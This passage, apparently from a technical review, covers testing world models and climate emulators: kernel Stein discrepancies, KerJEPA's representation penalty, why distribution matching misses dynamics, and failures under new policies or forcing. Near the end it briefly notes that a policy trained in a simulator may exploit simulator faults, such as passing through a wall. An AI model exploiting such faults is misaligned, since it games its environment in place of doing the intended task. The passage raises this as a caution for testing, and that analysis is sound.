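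Dividing each state into smaller regions helps more. *HealDA* suggests treating each square of 1,000 by 1,000 km as a roughly independent sample when training a model that predicts from the previous state. The Earth's surface holds about 510 such squares, so 7,300 days would supply 3.7 million local samples. However, a test on separate squares could not detect a fault in a pattern as large as El Niño. Latent vectors may allow a more sensitive test with the same number of days.

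### KerJEPA and the distribution of representations

Kernel Stein discrepancies (KSDs) are already used to train representations. In *KerJEPA*, Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) trained networks on still images, with no actions and no sequence of states. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues (2026) nevertheless list *KerJEPA* among the applications of the KSD to "learning world models".

Their networks turn each image into a vector. One term of the loss pulls together the vectors of different crops of the same image. That term alone would let a network give every image the same vector, so a second term penalises the discrepancy between the distribution of vectors and a fixed target distribution, usually a normal one. The discrepancy can be an MMD or a KSD. The KSD is convenient because the designers choose the target and know its score exactly.

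Zimmermann and colleagues also prove that the penalty in an earlier method, LeJEPA, is an MMD with a slowly decaying kernel. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a simple classifier using features from their largest network was 81.8 per cent accurate with the KSD penalty and 81.5 per cent with the MMD penalty. The best competing method of that size reached 80.9 per cent. These figures measure how useful the features are, not how well their distribution matches the target. The penalty applies to the output of the final layers, which users discard after training, so the features they keep may have a different distribution.

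As with the frozen robot, a perfect match would provide no information about dynamics. Suppose a world model moves its latent vector by the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) ξ

where ξ is a standard normal draw. This rule preserves the standard normal distribution for every ρ from −1 to 1. At ρ = 0 each state is unrelated to the last, and at ρ = 1 nothing ever moves. If the rule is instead z′ = 1.01z, the latent vectors grow without limit, even if every encoded training image fits the target perfectly.

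Park and colleagues found a milder mismatch in practice. Their latent SDE reproduced the distribution of Lorenz-63 states well, but its equations of motion were inaccurate, and it needed noise to imitate a deterministic system. Some climate models have no dynamics to test. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) describes cBottle, which generates atmospheric states directly from sea temperature and solar radiation instead of stepping through time.

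KerJEPA's penalty could still make a sample-side test easier, because it pushes latent vectors toward a target distribution with a known score. A tester could run a latent world model for many steps and compute the KSD of the resulting vectors. Encoded recordings will not match the target exactly, so the tester should compute their KSD too, as a baseline.

### When a policy changes the environment

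A simulator can match the states in its training data perfectly and still be wrong about a new policy. In the two-state environment of the previous section, the old policy always made the two next states equally likely. A simulator that ignores actions and picks the next state at random therefore matches the distribution of state sequences exactly. Under the new policy, the real environment spends 4/11 of its time in state 1, but the simulator still predicts one half. The tester can detect this error by comparing the joint distribution of states, actions and next states, but only for actions that appear in the log.

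Climate researchers face a similar problem when they change the conditions that drive an emulator. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares atmospheric emulators under the sea temperatures recorded from 1979 to 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), several reproduced the main features of the historical atmosphere, but their responses diverged under a uniform change in sea temperature. That review calls good historical performance necessary but insufficient.

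*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tests an ocean emulator under the conditions of 6,000 years ago. The emulator captured large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but had difficulty with the ocean interior. A lower mean squared error on the usual evaluations did not guarantee better results in this test.

A policy is harder to handle than a change in external conditions because it reacts to the simulator's output. Jiang and colleagues say that their method cannot handle control inputs that vary over time. A policy trained inside a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a simulated robot can pass through one wall. The fault hardly affects the statistics of logged behaviour if the real robot rarely touched that wall, but the new policy may use the shortcut on every trip.

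The earlier bound for Markov chains applies if, for every state and action, the simulator's probability of any event at the next step is within ε of the true probability. The error in the simulator's long-run distribution under the new policy is then at most ε/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which each simulator step under that policy shrinks differences between distributions. With ε = 0.001 and ρ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1. A comparison with logged data cannot establish ε for states that only the new policy reaches, so the tester would have to collect data there with the new policy or prove a bound on the simulator's one-step error.
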